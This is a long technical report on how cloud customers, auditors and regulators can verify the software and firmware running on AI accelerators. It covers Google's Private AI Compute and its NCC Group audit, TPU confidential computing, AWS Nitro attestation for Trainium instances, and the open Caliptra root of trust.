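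NCC Group's auditors often depended on Google for access. To check that crashing programs do not save users' data to disk, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs and showed that no memory dump appeared. Google said that only those three programs handle raw user data, which the auditors could not feasibly confirm. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services, but only lightly, and sometimes had to guess which description belonged to which service. They judged the administrators' access rules appropriate without checking how Google enforces them.

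Of NCC Group's eleven findings, three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings are flaws in Oak Session, the open-source library that handles the phone's encrypted session. They could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory by sending it too many messages or too much attestation data. NCC Group's summary rates this denial-of-service risk as low, while its table of findings rates both flaws as medium. Google said it was working on them.

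The third medium finding concerns timing. If only one phone requests a token shortly before a query arrives, Google can guess that the query came from that phone. Google replied that such matches are difficult because many people use the service at once. NCC Group agreed that this helps but still called timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider might carry one out undetected.

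One function in Oak Session checks that each successful attestation result belongs to the current encrypted session, so that nobody can reuse a result from another session. If there are no successful results, the function has nothing to check and reports success. NCC Group did not count this as a vulnerability because other code should prevent the situation, but it recommended that the function report failure instead.

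The public report lists no high or critical findings, and the consultants found the front-end server's code concise and well written. Their review is good evidence that Google built the reviewed software with care. Google paid for the review and helped set its scope, but NCC Group still stated publicly and plainly what Google could do to its users.

### The digest ledger

Google publishes digests (hashes) of the application binaries on Private AI Compute servers. It says each digest enters a public ledger before the binary handles any traffic. An outside verifier could use these digests as reference values. They cover the program that serves the model, whereas the reference values in Google's fleet attestation cover the software a machine boots before it receives a job.

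However, an outsider with the ledger has the reference values but no evidence to compare them with. The ledger shows which binaries Google says it has approved, but not which binary handled a particular phone's request. If Google ran a different binary and didn't list it, the ledger would look the same.

A digest also does not show what a program does unless readers have source code that compiles to the same hash. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Google had released no source code for the service, although it builds on Google's open-source Project Oak. The essay adds that outsiders could not fully reproduce Apple's or Meta's private-cloud builds either.

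NCC Group reviewed the Google Transparency Log, a tamper-resistant record that appears to underlie the ledger, and the instructions for tracing a binary's endorsement (a signed statement approving the binary) back to its source code. The instructions did not explain how an auditor could check that an endorsement's signing key was legitimate, so an endorsement signed with an attacker's key would have passed. The sample data also omitted the check that an endorsement appears in Rekor, a log that records signatures. Some binaries might depend on separate configuration files that the log did not track, in which case someone could change a program's behaviour without changing its digest.

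Google's tool for checking endorsements printed any input to the screen, so an attacker could make it display a message saying that a fake binary was valid. Google later said it had fixed this flaw.

The most important limit was that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to follow the procedure, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether anyone had compromised the service. According to NCC Group, the system is meant to make any departure from Google's promises easy for third parties to detect. The service did not yet meet that aim in November 2025.

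### Google's plan to open the evidence

Google said at launch that a future release would let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. They could then confirm that the evidence contained only binaries that Google had endorsed for this service and that third parties could inspect. Google also planned more audits, wider access to code and binaries, and rewards for researchers who find flaws.

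Google had carried out part of this plan by late September 2026, but there is no clear confirmation that experts can inspect the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces a memory that persists between sessions. Help Net Security's coverage of this feature, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), reports that Google has published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Google has also invited privacy specialists to review the architecture and the verification protocols.

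The same article says devices "will be able to" verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. If the phone receives signed measurements and compares them with the public record, customers could check the evidence themselves, at least for the servers whose evidence reaches the phone. If the phone continues to accept a key that Google releases after an internal check, customers still have to rely on Borg Prime. The article does not make clear which of these Google means, or whether the phone's check will extend to the TPU platform.

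Persistent memory makes the answer more important. The original service discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so a modified server could copy only what passed through it. Help Net Security explains that with persistent memory, the user's device holds the keys to a stored database, and an enclave temporarily decrypts information from it to answer a request. A modified server that the device accepted as genuine might reach information from months of earlier sessions.

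### An audit compared with evidence on request

An audit can reveal things that attestation cannot. NCC Group's consultants read source code, questioned engineers and considered whether the design made sense. Signed measurements would have identified the Oak Session library but would not have shown that a flood of messages could exhaust its memory.

But the audit applies only to the software and settings the consultants saw in 2025, including one version of Oak Session and the rules for outgoing traffic as of 20 June. Google updates the service frequently, as it should to fix flaws, and each update makes it less certain that the findings still describe the running system. A new audit takes months, whereas an outsider with access to attestation evidence can request it again after every update, or at times the operator does not expect.

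If an auditor published the digest of each binary it had reviewed, and a phone received evidence with the same digest, the user would know that the audit applied to that server's software. NCC Group identifies the version of Oak Session it reviewed, but its public report does not list digests for the server binaries. If Google had replaced the front-end server with a modified one the day after the audit ended, the report would still have been accurate about the old server, and users' phones would have kept accepting the same key. An outsider who could request evidence from the new server would have received a digest that did not match any software the auditors had approved.

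## What Google Cloud customers can verify about a TPU

Unlike a user of Private AI Compute, a company that rents TPUs from Google Cloud chooses the software that runs on them. It knows its own training code and model, but not what firmware the TPU runs or what Google's software does beneath the company's code. It has to trust Google on both unless it can request evidence.

Google Cloud does offer Confidential VMs, which give customers evidence of this kind. A virtual machine (VM) is a share of a physical server that works like a separate computer, and a Confidential VM runs inside a TEE with its memory encrypted.

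### Confidential VMs work with GPUs but not TPUs

Customers cannot attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* as of August 2026. TechRadar reported in mid-November that Google's documentation still contained this rule. Google Cloud's release notes for Confidential VMs list several new processors and GPUs up to August 2026, but no TPU. The restriction applies to Trillium and Ironwood, the two newest generations that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists as generally available.

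Confidential VMs support two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes the head of the software company Vertebrae, who chose the RTX PRO 6000 machines because the company needed hardware-signed attestation that both the CPU and the GPU were running in a TEE. A customer who rents an Ironwood TPU cannot get the same assurance through Confidential VMs.

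However, each of Google's confidential GPU machines has only one GPU, and Google Cloud does not support joining them into clusters. A customer could use one of these machines to serve a model or fine-tune a modestly sized one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so the confidential GPU machines could not do that either.

Some Confidential VM customers already read raw evidence with their own software. In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of attestation reports from VMs that use AMD's SEV-SNP, and Google Cloud warned that customers' programs for reading the old format might break. Earlier that year, remote attestation had stopped working on SEV-SNP and Intel machines that ran certain new versions of Linux, and customers had to go back to older versions to restore it. Customers who check evidence themselves instead of trusting the operator have to do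 this kind of maintenance.

The same notes list security flaws in AMD's Turin processors in October 2025, in the firmware for TDX, Intel's TEE technology, in February 2026, and in SEV-SNP machines in April 2026. After such a discovery, a customer can check the version of the processor's security firmware in an SEV-SNP report and refuse to send data to a machine that lacks the fix. If someone finds a flaw in TPU firmware, a customer without similar evidence has to wait for Google to announce that it has repaired the fleet.

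### Measurements of the host

TPU customers might still be able to get boot measurements through Shielded VM, a Google Cloud feature that gives a virtual machine a virtual TPM to record how it booted. Confidential VM doesn't allow TPUs, but Shielded VM is a separate feature, so whether a TPU machine can have a virtual TPM remains an open question.

If TPU machines have a vTPM, it would record the VM's firmware, bootloader and kernel but not the TPU's firmware. A program on the host could fetch a signed measurement from the TPU and add it to a PCR, but only if the TPU responded to requests from the customer's software.

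The signature would also be weaker evidence than one from a physical TPM made by another company, because in a cloud the operator usually runs the virtual TPM as software and certifies its key. A customer could use the signature to detect that an intruder had replaced the kernel in its VM, but not to rule out that Google had changed the virtual TPM to report false values.

According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the next TPUs, the 8t and 8i, offer "bare metal" access, which means the customer's software runs on the server without Google's virtualisation layer. If these chips accept the same kind of PCIe messages as Ironwood, a customer's program might be able to challenge a TPU directly. Google would have to allow this, and the customer would need a root certificate and reference values to check the reply. Both chips were still "coming soon" in November 2026.

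### Who judges a Confidential VM

Google runs a verifier for Confidential VMs called Google Cloud Attestation, which checks a machine's evidence and returns an attestation result as a signed token. A customer can encrypt its data and set its key server to release the decryption key only to a machine with a suitable token. Google both operates the machine and issues the attestation result.

Since June 2026, customers of one service, Confidential Space, have been able to choose Intel Trust Authority as the verifier. Confidential Space lets several organisations compute on pooled data without showing it to each other or to Google. For example, two hospitals could train a model on both sets of patient records. Each encrypts its records and releases the key only after a verifier confirms that the agreed program is running in a genuine TEE. Lugani and Narjala write that with Intel as the verifier,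 the hospitals no longer depend on the cloud provider for this check.

On a machine with an Intel processor, Intel is then both the manufacturer and the verifier. This requires little extra trust from the hospitals, because they already have to trust Intel to make a processor that isolates their data. They benefit because Google cannot approve a different program without Intel noticing.

Confidential Space also supports H100 GPUs. Lugani and Narjala describe this as a separate update and do not say whether Intel's service checks the GPU's evidence or only the CPU's. They do not mention TPUs.

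DigiCert, which issues website certificates, announced another independent service on the same day. DigiCert (2026) describes itself as a neutral third-party root of trust that will verify workloads and infrastructure in Google Cloud, in addition to Google's own attestation. The announcement gives no date from which customers can use the service and names no processor or accelerator. It also leaves unclear whether DigiCert will appraise the hardware's evidence itself or certify Google's verdict. If DigiCert only certifies Google's verdict, a customer who doubts Google gains very little.

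People who don't rent a machine themselves may also be able to make these checks. Google has released open-source software that lets an app confirm, before it sends a prompt, that the server is running an authorised program inside a TEE. A clinic that uses software like Vertebrae on Google Cloud could have its own app check the server instead of relying on the software company's assurance.

To verify a TPU, each of these services needs the TPU's signed measurements, a root certificate and reference values. NVIDIA can supply the certificate and reference values for its GPUs in Google Cloud, but Google has to supply all three for a TPU.

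### TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, which may change this. AMD, which supplies the host processors, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Private AI Compute had already been using attested TPUs for a year, but Google runs that service itself and customers cannot rent its machines.

The 8tx contains the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's new chip for large-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports two main differences from the 8t system. The 8tx's host is a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor instead of Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor, and its TPUs communicate over a network called Boardfly, which takes fewer hops to cross. Google has not said why it changed the host.

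Google intends the 8tx for regulated companies and governments that want to run AI models on sensitive data. It is mainly for inference, but customers can also train on it at a small scale. *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* (Kumari) lists fine-tuning on private data, distilling large models into smaller ones, and training agents by reinforcement learning. Customers could do all three without moving their data to another cluster.

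| System | Host processor | Confidential computing | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, one GPU per machine | Intel, with TDX | Yes | Available since July 2025 |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, one GPU per machine | AMD, with SEV | Yes | Available since August 2026 |
| Ironwood TPU | Intel | No | Available |
| TPU 8t and 8i | Google Axion | None announced | Coming soon |
| TPU 8tx | AMD, with SEV | Announced | Coming soon |

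The main technical problem for a system like the 8tx is letting an accelerator into a TEE. A TEE normally blocks other devices from its memory so that an operator can't plug in one that copies everything. But a TPU needs fast, direct access to the data it works on. AMD's solution is to verify the accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it access to protected memory. Prompts, model weights and intermediate data then stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU. AMD describes the protection during computation on the TPU as hardware isolation, and does not state whether the TPU encrypts its own memory.

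AMD does not specify who verifies the accelerator, which is the most important detail for an outside verifier. The customer's own VM might send the TPU a nonce, check the signed reply and refuse to share memory with a chip it did not recognise. The customer could then keep the reply or pass it to an auditor. Alternatively, AMD's security firmware might verify the TPU and report the outcome, so the customer would rely on AMD, which doesn't run the data centre. Or Google's software might do it, much as Google's job scheduler already checks machines before giving them work. The customer would then rely on Google's statement that the TPU had passed.

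The check would catch altered firmware if the "security configuration" includes a hash of the TPU's firmware. If it covers only settings, such as whether debugging is off, a genuine TPU with altered firmware might pass.

Tom's Hardware notes that details of attestation for the 8tx are missing, along with the release date, the price and the number of chips in a system. Customers therefore can't yet tell whether they will receive signed evidence, or which root certificate and reference values they could use to check it. The announcement establishes that Google and AMD intend to check the TPU, but not that they will show customers the result.

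Even the evidence about the host is uncertain, because AMD's TEE technology, SEV, comes in several versions, and AMD mentions the "SEV capabilities" of the 8tx host without naming a version. With SEV-SNP, software inside the VM can ask the processor for a signed report. Google Cloud describes the operating systems for SEV-SNP as supporting "isolation and attestation", but those for basic SEV as supporting only SEV. It offers SEV-SNP only on machines with third-generation EPYC processors, and its existing machines with fifth-generation processors use basic SEV.

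#### Links between TPUs

A large model does not fit on one TPU, so customers split it across many, which constantly exchange intermediate results. AMD writes that data stays encrypted in transit "among the host and accelerators". That wording clearly covers the link between the host and each TPU, but it is unclear whether it also covers Boardfly, the network between TPUs.

If Boardfly traffic is not encrypted, someone with access to the cables might be able to read customers' data. According to Tom's Hardware, a message can take up to seven hops in a group of 1,024 chips, compared with up to 16 in the 8t's network. NVIDIA's NVL72 system, by contrast, puts 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them into a single security domain.

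Even with encryption, the customer would need to know that every TPU in the group had passed the check, because one altered chip could receive part of the model as a legitimate member of the group. For a job on 1,024 chips, the customer would want 1,024 signed replies, or one statement from a component that had collected them and whose software the customer could inspect.

#### What the shared silicon may mean for training

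The 8tx and the 8t contain the same chip, but Google describes only the 8tx as confidential. AMD says the TPU works with the host processor to extend protection to the accelerators, so the chip probably contains some of the necessary hardware, which the 8t would then have too. Google Cloud says a single 8t system will have 9,600 chips for large-scale training.

Confidential training on the 8t would then depend on hosts, networks and software, which are easier to change than a chip. The host is an obvious obstacle, since TechRadar found no Axion machines on Google's list of supported Confidential VMs. But attestation requires less than confidential computing. Google could show a customer signed firmware measurements from an 8t without encrypting the customer's data, and those measurements might be all a regulator needed to learn what firmware a training cluster was running.

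### TPUs outside Google's data centres

Until recently, Google operated nearly all of its TPUs itself. *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* (Gardizy) reports that Google announced on an earnings call that it would sell TPUs for customers to use in their own data centres. By November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) listed deployment in customers' data centres among the current uses of TPUs and put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100.

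The 8tx is part of this plan. TechRadar, citing Data Center Knowledge, reports that Mark Lohmeyer, a Google Cloud vice president, told journalists that select customers would be able to install it in their own buildings. Oracle has also said it will offer TPUs on its cloud. Lohmeyer argued the technology makes the people who physically run a machine less likely to access sensitive data, even in a third party's facility.

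Suppose a bank installs an 8tx system in its own building to run an AI developer's model. The bank wants to keep its customers' records from the developer, and the developer doesn't want the bank to copy the model's weights. The bank is now the operator and the developer is an outside verifier. The developer could send the weights encrypted and release the key only after checking evidence from the host and every TPU. Without that evidence, it would have to rely on a contract with the bank.

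Google would not be running the machine, so a false statement from Google alone would not give the bank the weights. But the bank's technicians could open the machine and spend months attacking it, and neither AMD's release nor the press coverage specifies which physical attacks the 8tx can withstand.

Google would also have to decide who checks the attestation evidence from these machines. Its fleet attestation relies on its own scheduler, repair systems and records of each machine. A machine in the bank's building could report back to Google, but some governments might not accept that. If the bank or the developer checks the evidence instead, Google will have to give them a root certificate and reference values. After sharing those files with some customers, Google will find it harder to argue that they are too sensitive to share with customers who rent TPUs in its cloud.

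### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Apple and Google announced in June 2026 that part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute is moving to Google Cloud. Apple decides which software its devices will trust there. According to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machines, NVIDIA's confidential computing protects data on Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan chip checks how the host boots.

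Patil and Lagar-Cavilla give no reason for the choice of Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and they do not mention TPUs. The choice is therefore not evidence that Apple considered and rejected TPUs, or that TPUs would have failed Apple's requirements.

Apple's arrangement is still a useful standard for the 8tx. Google operates the machines in that system but makes neither the processor nor the GPU. An 8tx would have an AMD processor, but Google would both make and operate the TPU. If the AMD processor itself checks the TPU and signs the result, it might provide the second, independent root of trust that Apple requires. However, it would presumably check the TPU against a certificate from Google.

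Most companies that rent TPUs could write software that, like Apple's devices, refuses any server that fails their checks, but only if Google gives them the evidence. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla promise that the work with Apple "will benefit all Google Cloud customers", but they don't name a feature or a date.

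## What AWS customers can verify about a Trainium instance

AWS gives some Trainium customers a signed statement that they can request and check themselves. Google Cloud does not yet offer this for TPUs. The customer supplies the nonce, and anyone can download the root certificate. The statement covers the software that the customer loaded on the host, but it has no entry for the Trainium chips that do the training.

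AWS rents out computers, usually virtual machines, through a service called EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud). It calls each rented computer an instance. Trainium instance types are named Trn1, Trn2 and Trn3, after the generation of the chip.

### The Nitro System

EC2 servers run on the Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017. Nitro moves the management of a server onto separate hardware, away from the processor that runs the customer's programs. AWS's *Confidential computing* names its main parts:

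- Nitro Cards handle the server's network and storage traffic and control the server as a whole.
- The Nitro Security Chip is the server's root of trust. It guards the firmware against unauthorised changes.
- The Nitro Hypervisor is the software that divides one server among several virtual machines.

Most commercial hypervisors give an administrator full access to the machine. AWS writes that it limited its own hypervisor to three tasks: starting and stopping virtual machines on command, dividing memory and processors among them, and connecting each one to its devices. An accelerator gets a pass-through connection, which lets the customer's virtual machine exchange data with the chip directly.

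According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the Nitro cards were designed by Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, and AWS engineers write their firmware. Annapurna also designs Trainium. So Amazon makes both the accelerator and the hardware that protects the server, and it also runs the data centre.

AWS's central claim about Nitro is that no person or system can log in to a server, read an instance's memory or reach data on encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands, and AWS says none of these commands gives access to customer data. The claim also covers data that customers send to an accelerator. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS applying the claim to Trainium instances by name.

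### Design, contract and outside review

AWS supports this claim with a published design, a contract term and a review by outside consultants.

Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the Nitro Cards are physically separate from the customer's workload, that the servers have no login or debugging interface, and that AWS logs every use of the administrative commands. Much of this is hard for an outsider to confirm because it concerns what the system lacks. To be sure that none of the code provides a way in, an outsider would have to examine all of it.

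In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof. According to Wilson, the proof covers the engine's logic and shows that no unauthorised information can flow between virtual machines. This is much stronger evidence than testing for the code it covers. Customers still have to trust AWS to run that code, because AWS gives them no signed hash of it. Wilson does not list the instance types that use the engine, and none of the properties he lists concerns an accelerator's firmware.

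In May 2023, AWS (2023) announced that it had added the no-access claim to its service terms. In the current version, AWS promises that "there are no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read or change a customer's content on a Nitro instance. AWS has a good reason to keep this promise, because a customer can make a legal claim if it is false. But the customer would first have to find out, and the same terms have customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. The term covers access to content by AWS's staff but doesn't cover which firmware a Trainium chip runs. A regulator or auditor who is not a customer has no contract to enforce.

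AWS also limits its promises for hardware in other people's buildings. It rents out servers called Outposts for customers to install on their own premises, and any commitment that depends on AWS's control of physical security does not apply to Outposts. If AWS places Trainium in other companies' data centres, as it is reportedly testing, it may write different terms, but it will have the same difficulty in promising what happens there.

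The outside review came from NCC Group, the consultancy that later examined Google's Private AI Compute. AWS hired it in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture, and NCC Group published the report in May 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition, go through seven claims:

1. No AWS employee can log in to the underlying server.
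2. No administrative command can reach customer content on that server.
3. No employee can reach content on a server's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
4. No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software that comes from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a server directly.

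Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven. They also found that AWS had planned for a malicious insider. Staff receive short-lived tokens with quotas, so one person abusing them could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

The review covered only the administrative commands, how AWS develops and deploys them, and who may use them. It left out the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and physical security. The consultants mostly interviewed Nitro's engineers and read AWS's internal documents. They ran no tests and did not examine the implementation in depth, and they state that they cannot confirm AWS built the system as designed. NCC Group's consultants did read source code in the Private AI Compute audit.

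Trainium is outside the review's scope, but AWS cites the review in a post on generative AI, just after naming Trainium instances among those that Nitro protects. The review partly supports that claim, because staff manage those servers with the same kind of commands that it covers. It does not cover what the chip does with the data it receives.

Redford and Kuan also decline to give any assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or because someone forces it to. As at Google, one dishonest employee would find it very hard to reach a customer's data, but AWS as a whole could write new software, sign it and deploy it through the proper channels.

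### EC2 instance attestation, step by step

Nitro protects an instance from AWS's staff, not from the customer's own administrators. A customer could lock those administrators out, but until recently it could not prove to anyone that it had done so. AWS (2025) introduced EC2 instance attestation in September 2025 to make such proof possible.

Suppose a drug company agrees to let an AI developer train a model on its laboratory data, using a Trn2 instance. The drug company trusts AWS but worries that the developer will keep a copy of the data. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a procedure that they could use as follows:

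1. The developer builds an attestable machine image. A machine image is the package of operating system and programs from which an instance boots, and an attestable one lets a few hashes identify all its code. The developer includes the training program and leaves out any means of logging in.
2. The build also produces the image's reference measurements. The drug company studies the image and records these values.
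3. The developer launches an instance from the image. As it boots, the instance's virtual TPM, called NitroTPM, stores hashes of the boot software in its PCRs.
4. The drug company sends a nonce. Software on the instance creates a key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the nonce and the public key.
5. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document, and the instance sends it to the drug company.
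6. The drug company verifies the signature and the certificate chain up to AWS's root certificate. It then checks the nonce and compares the PCRs with its reference measurements.
7. If everything matches, the drug company encrypts the key to its data with the public key from the document. Only the instance can decrypt the reply.

This procedure depends on the instance having no login. If the developer's administrators could open a command shell on it, one of them could create a key pair, request a genuine attestation document containing the public key, and receive the key to the data. The PCRs would still be correct, because the instance had booted the agreed image.

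Customers can leave the checks to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys. They write the reference measurements into a key's policy, and KMS uses the key only for an instance whose document matches them. This is convenient, but it makes AWS the verifier as well as the signer. A drug company with its own key server can do the checks itself, using instructions that AWS publishes.

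### What the attestation document contains

AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* specifies nine fields. The customer can fill in three of them directly, with up to 1,024 bytes each.

| Field | Contents | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document | AWS |
| timestamp | Time at which the module created the document | AWS |
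| digest | Name of the hash function for the PCRs, SHA-384 | AWS |
| nitrotpm_pcrs | PCR values at that time | NitroTPM, mostly from the software that the customer booted |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document | AWS |
| cabundle | Certificates that link this one to the root | AWS |
| public_key | Key with which the recipient can encrypt a reply | Customer |
| user_data | Any other data that the customer wants in the signed document | Customer |
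| nonce | Number that the recipient chose | Customer, on the recipient's behalf |

A training program can put its own statements in the user_data field, such as the hash of a model checkpoint. The signature shows that software on the instance supplied the data, but AWS doesn't vouch that the data is true. A recipient who has studied the program and checked the PCRs can judge how the program produced the data.

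Most of the evidence is in the PCRs, and AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains each one. On an ordinary computer, PCR0 and PCR1 record the earliest boot code. On an EC2 instance, AWS controls that code and keeps both registers at constant values so that it can update the code safely. Customers therefore don't have to change their reference values after every AWS update, but they also can't detect an update from these registers, whether it fixes a flaw or introduces one.

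To identify an attestable image, a verifier normally checks PCR4 and PCR12. PCR4 holds a hash of the programs that start the operating system. In an attestable image, these programs contain the hashes of the software that may load later and block anything else, so PCR4 identifies all of that software too. PCR12 records the options passed to the boot program, which the verifier also needs because they can change how the program behaves.

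PCR7 is an alternative for customers who update their images often. It records whose signatures the instance accepts at boot, so its value stays the same when the customer signs a new image with the same certificate. But an old image with a known flaw will also pass the check unless the customer switches to a new certificate.

These registers don't record what the program does with its inputs. A training program that downloads its settings from the internet each morning could train two quite different models on successive days with identical PCRs. The drug company has to check for this kind of behavior when it reads the code. AWS makes customers responsible for how they configure their images.

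AWS publishes the root certificate with a fingerprint for checking the download. The certificate is valid for 30 years. AWS tells verifiers to check that every certificate in the chain is in date but to turn off revocation checks, through which they would normally learn that a key had been stolen. If someone stole a signing key, verifiers who followed these instructions would keep accepting its signatures until a certificate in the chain expired.

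The chain ends with AWS because NitroTPM is a virtual device. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes it as part of the Nitro System. The hypervisor, which is AWS's own software, signs the document, so AWS could sign a false one about a Trn2 instance without anyone's help. On some of Google Cloud's Confidential VMs, by contrast, AMD's processor signs the report.

### Which Trainium instances support it

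AWS announced that attestation works for "instances with AI chips and GPUs". AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the instance types that customers must use. In April 2026, the list included the second-generation Trainium instances, Trn2 and a variant called Trn2u, but not Trn1 or Trn3. It also included Inf1 and Inf2, which use Inferentia, AWS's chip for running trained models.

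In July 2026, AWS's list for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres, had the same two Trainium entries. It also included newer NVIDIA machines that had been missing in April, so AWS had been extending support to other accelerators. AWS gives no reason for leaving out Trn3 and no date for adding it, though it may have done so since. Anthropic uses both Trainium2 and Trainium3, so by these lists it could have requested attestation documents only for its Trainium2 instances.

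NitroTPM also does not work on Outposts, which the customer physically controls. A third party who needed to check that customer's software there would therefore have no attestation document.

AWS has an older attestation feature, Nitro Enclaves, which customers have used since 2020. An enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer splits off from their own instance to handle secrets. It has its own memory and processor cores but no persistent storage or ordinary network connection, and the instance's administrators cannot log in to it. Customers can also check an enclave's attestation documents.

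As of April 2024, enclaves were of little use for training because they could not use accelerators. AWS wrote that month that enclaves ran only on the CPU, in a post reproduced in HKU SPACE's *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*. AWS also announced a plan to let customers send encrypted data to a Trainium2 chip after attestation. Its later descriptions of enclaves do not mention accelerators.

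AWS seems to have carried out much of that plan through instance attestation. It attests to the whole instance, with its accelerators attached, so no enclave needs access to the chip. *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarises a talk in which two AWS product managers presented instance attestation as the way to protect models and data on GPUs and AI accelerators. The protection they described comes from controlling the software that sends data to the chip. The summary does not mention a signed statement from the chip itself.

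### The Trainium chip's own firmware

The attestation document has no field that identifies a Trainium chip. It does not include a chip's serial number, a hash of its firmware or the number of chips attached to the instance. AWS states separately that a Trn1 instance has 16 chips, and its technical description of the first Trainium covers the chip's computing cores and memory. AWS's attestation documentation places the root of trust in the Nitro System and does not mention one inside Trainium. But AWS may well have built one into the chip for its own use, as Google did with Ironwood, and published nothing about it.

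It is also unclear how far Nitro protects the firmware on a Trainium chip. The Nitro Security Chip guards the server's "system firmware", but AWS does not specify whether this includes an accelerator's firmware. Redford and Kuan's review describes signed software on every component of Nitro but doesn't list Trainium among them.

A customer could try to fill the gap with its own program on the instance, which would read the number of visible chips and their reported firmware versions from the Trainium driver and put them in user_data. The drug company would then know that the program had accurately recorded what the chips reported. But a chip with altered firmware could still report the approved version. To rule this out, the chip would need its own root of trust to measure the firmware and sign the result.

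AWS says it encrypts all traffic over its Elastic Fabric Adapter, the network that joins Trainium2 instances for large training jobs. This does not cover the links between Trainium chips inside an instance, or the chips' memory. AWS also says it always encrypts the main memory of instances with recent processors, but that is the host's memory, not the Trainium chips'.

### The five questions for a Trn2 instance

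An outside verifier can have its own nonce included in the attestation document if the customer cooperates, because software on the customer's instance has to request the document. The root certificate is public. A Trn2 instance therefore meets both criteria, although the certificate leads to AWS, the operator, rather than to an independent manufacturer.

The customer generates the reference values for its own image and can give them to anyone. An outsider who doesn't trust the customer will want to rebuild the image from its source and check that the hashes match. *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarises a demonstration at AWS's annual conference in which engineers packaged a language-model application with Nix, a tool meant for builds that give the same result every time. The registers for AWS's own early boot code are constant, so there is nothing to compare.

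The attestation document does not cover the accelerator, but it provides better evidence about the workload than Google's fleet attestation does. If a customer builds the training code into an attestable image, the PCRs will identify that code. The measurement excludes data and models loaded later unless the program records them.

AWS gives its customers a document that describes only the host, which they can check themselves or pass on. Google's scheduler can challenge every root of trust in a machine, but outsiders can't see the replies.

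### Who gains from a document that AWS signs

AWS argues that the most important purpose of confidential computing is to protect customers from the cloud operator, and that Nitro's "always on" protection does this on every instance without any change to the customer's code. If that is right, most customers need no further proof. For example, a bank that rents a Trn2 instance and worries about a curious AWS technician is already protected, and a contract term backs the promise. The bank wouldn't learn much more about AWS from an attestation document, because AWS signs it.

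This explains why AWS aims attestation at the customer's own staff and business partners. The customer checks a statement by AWS about software the customer chose. The drug company needs this kind of check, because the developer cannot forge AWS's signature and AWS has no obvious reason to help the developer steal laboratory data.

The argument is weaker for someone who distrusts both the customer and AWS. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, describes a setup in which a model owner, a data owner and a service provider run a model together. Each owner would want to keep its secrets "without needing to trust the other two parties". On a Trn2 instance, the attestation document can protect the two owners from each other, but both still have to trust AWS if AWS is the service provider.

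A regulator checking a developer's training run may be in the same position. If the developer is Anthropic, the regulator could reasonably ask whether AWS would resist a request from so large a customer. An attestation document would still be better evidence than a letter from the developer, because if AWS signed a false one, it could later be exposed. But AWS could change the firmware on the Trainium chips without signing anything false, because the document doesn't cover those chips.

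## How the open-source Caliptra root of trust produces evidence

An attestation document for a Trn2 instance leaves out the Trainium chips because no component inside those chips signs any part of it. An accelerator could have its own root of trust, which would measure the chip's firmware and sign the measurements. Google has put one in Ironwood but has published little about how it works. Caliptra is a root of trust with a public design, so anyone can read how it derives its keys and what its signatures cover.

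Caliptra started in the Open Compute Project, through which cloud companies and hardware makers share data-centre designs. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, now hosts the source code. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a block of logic and firmware that a company builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. The block gives the chip an identity, stores measurements of what the chip boots and signs them on request.

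The block contains a small processor, read-only code, cryptographic circuits and a key vault. The circuits can use the vault's secrets, but software cannot read them. In the formal release of version 2.0, the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Caliptra boots and derives its keys in under 200 milliseconds, then its processor idles until another part of the chip sends a request.

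The specification is at version 2.1, but its main document is still a draft with unfinished passages, so details may change. The specification distinguishes the vendor, which makes the chip, from the owner, which deploys it. A cloud company that designs accelerators for its own data centres is both.

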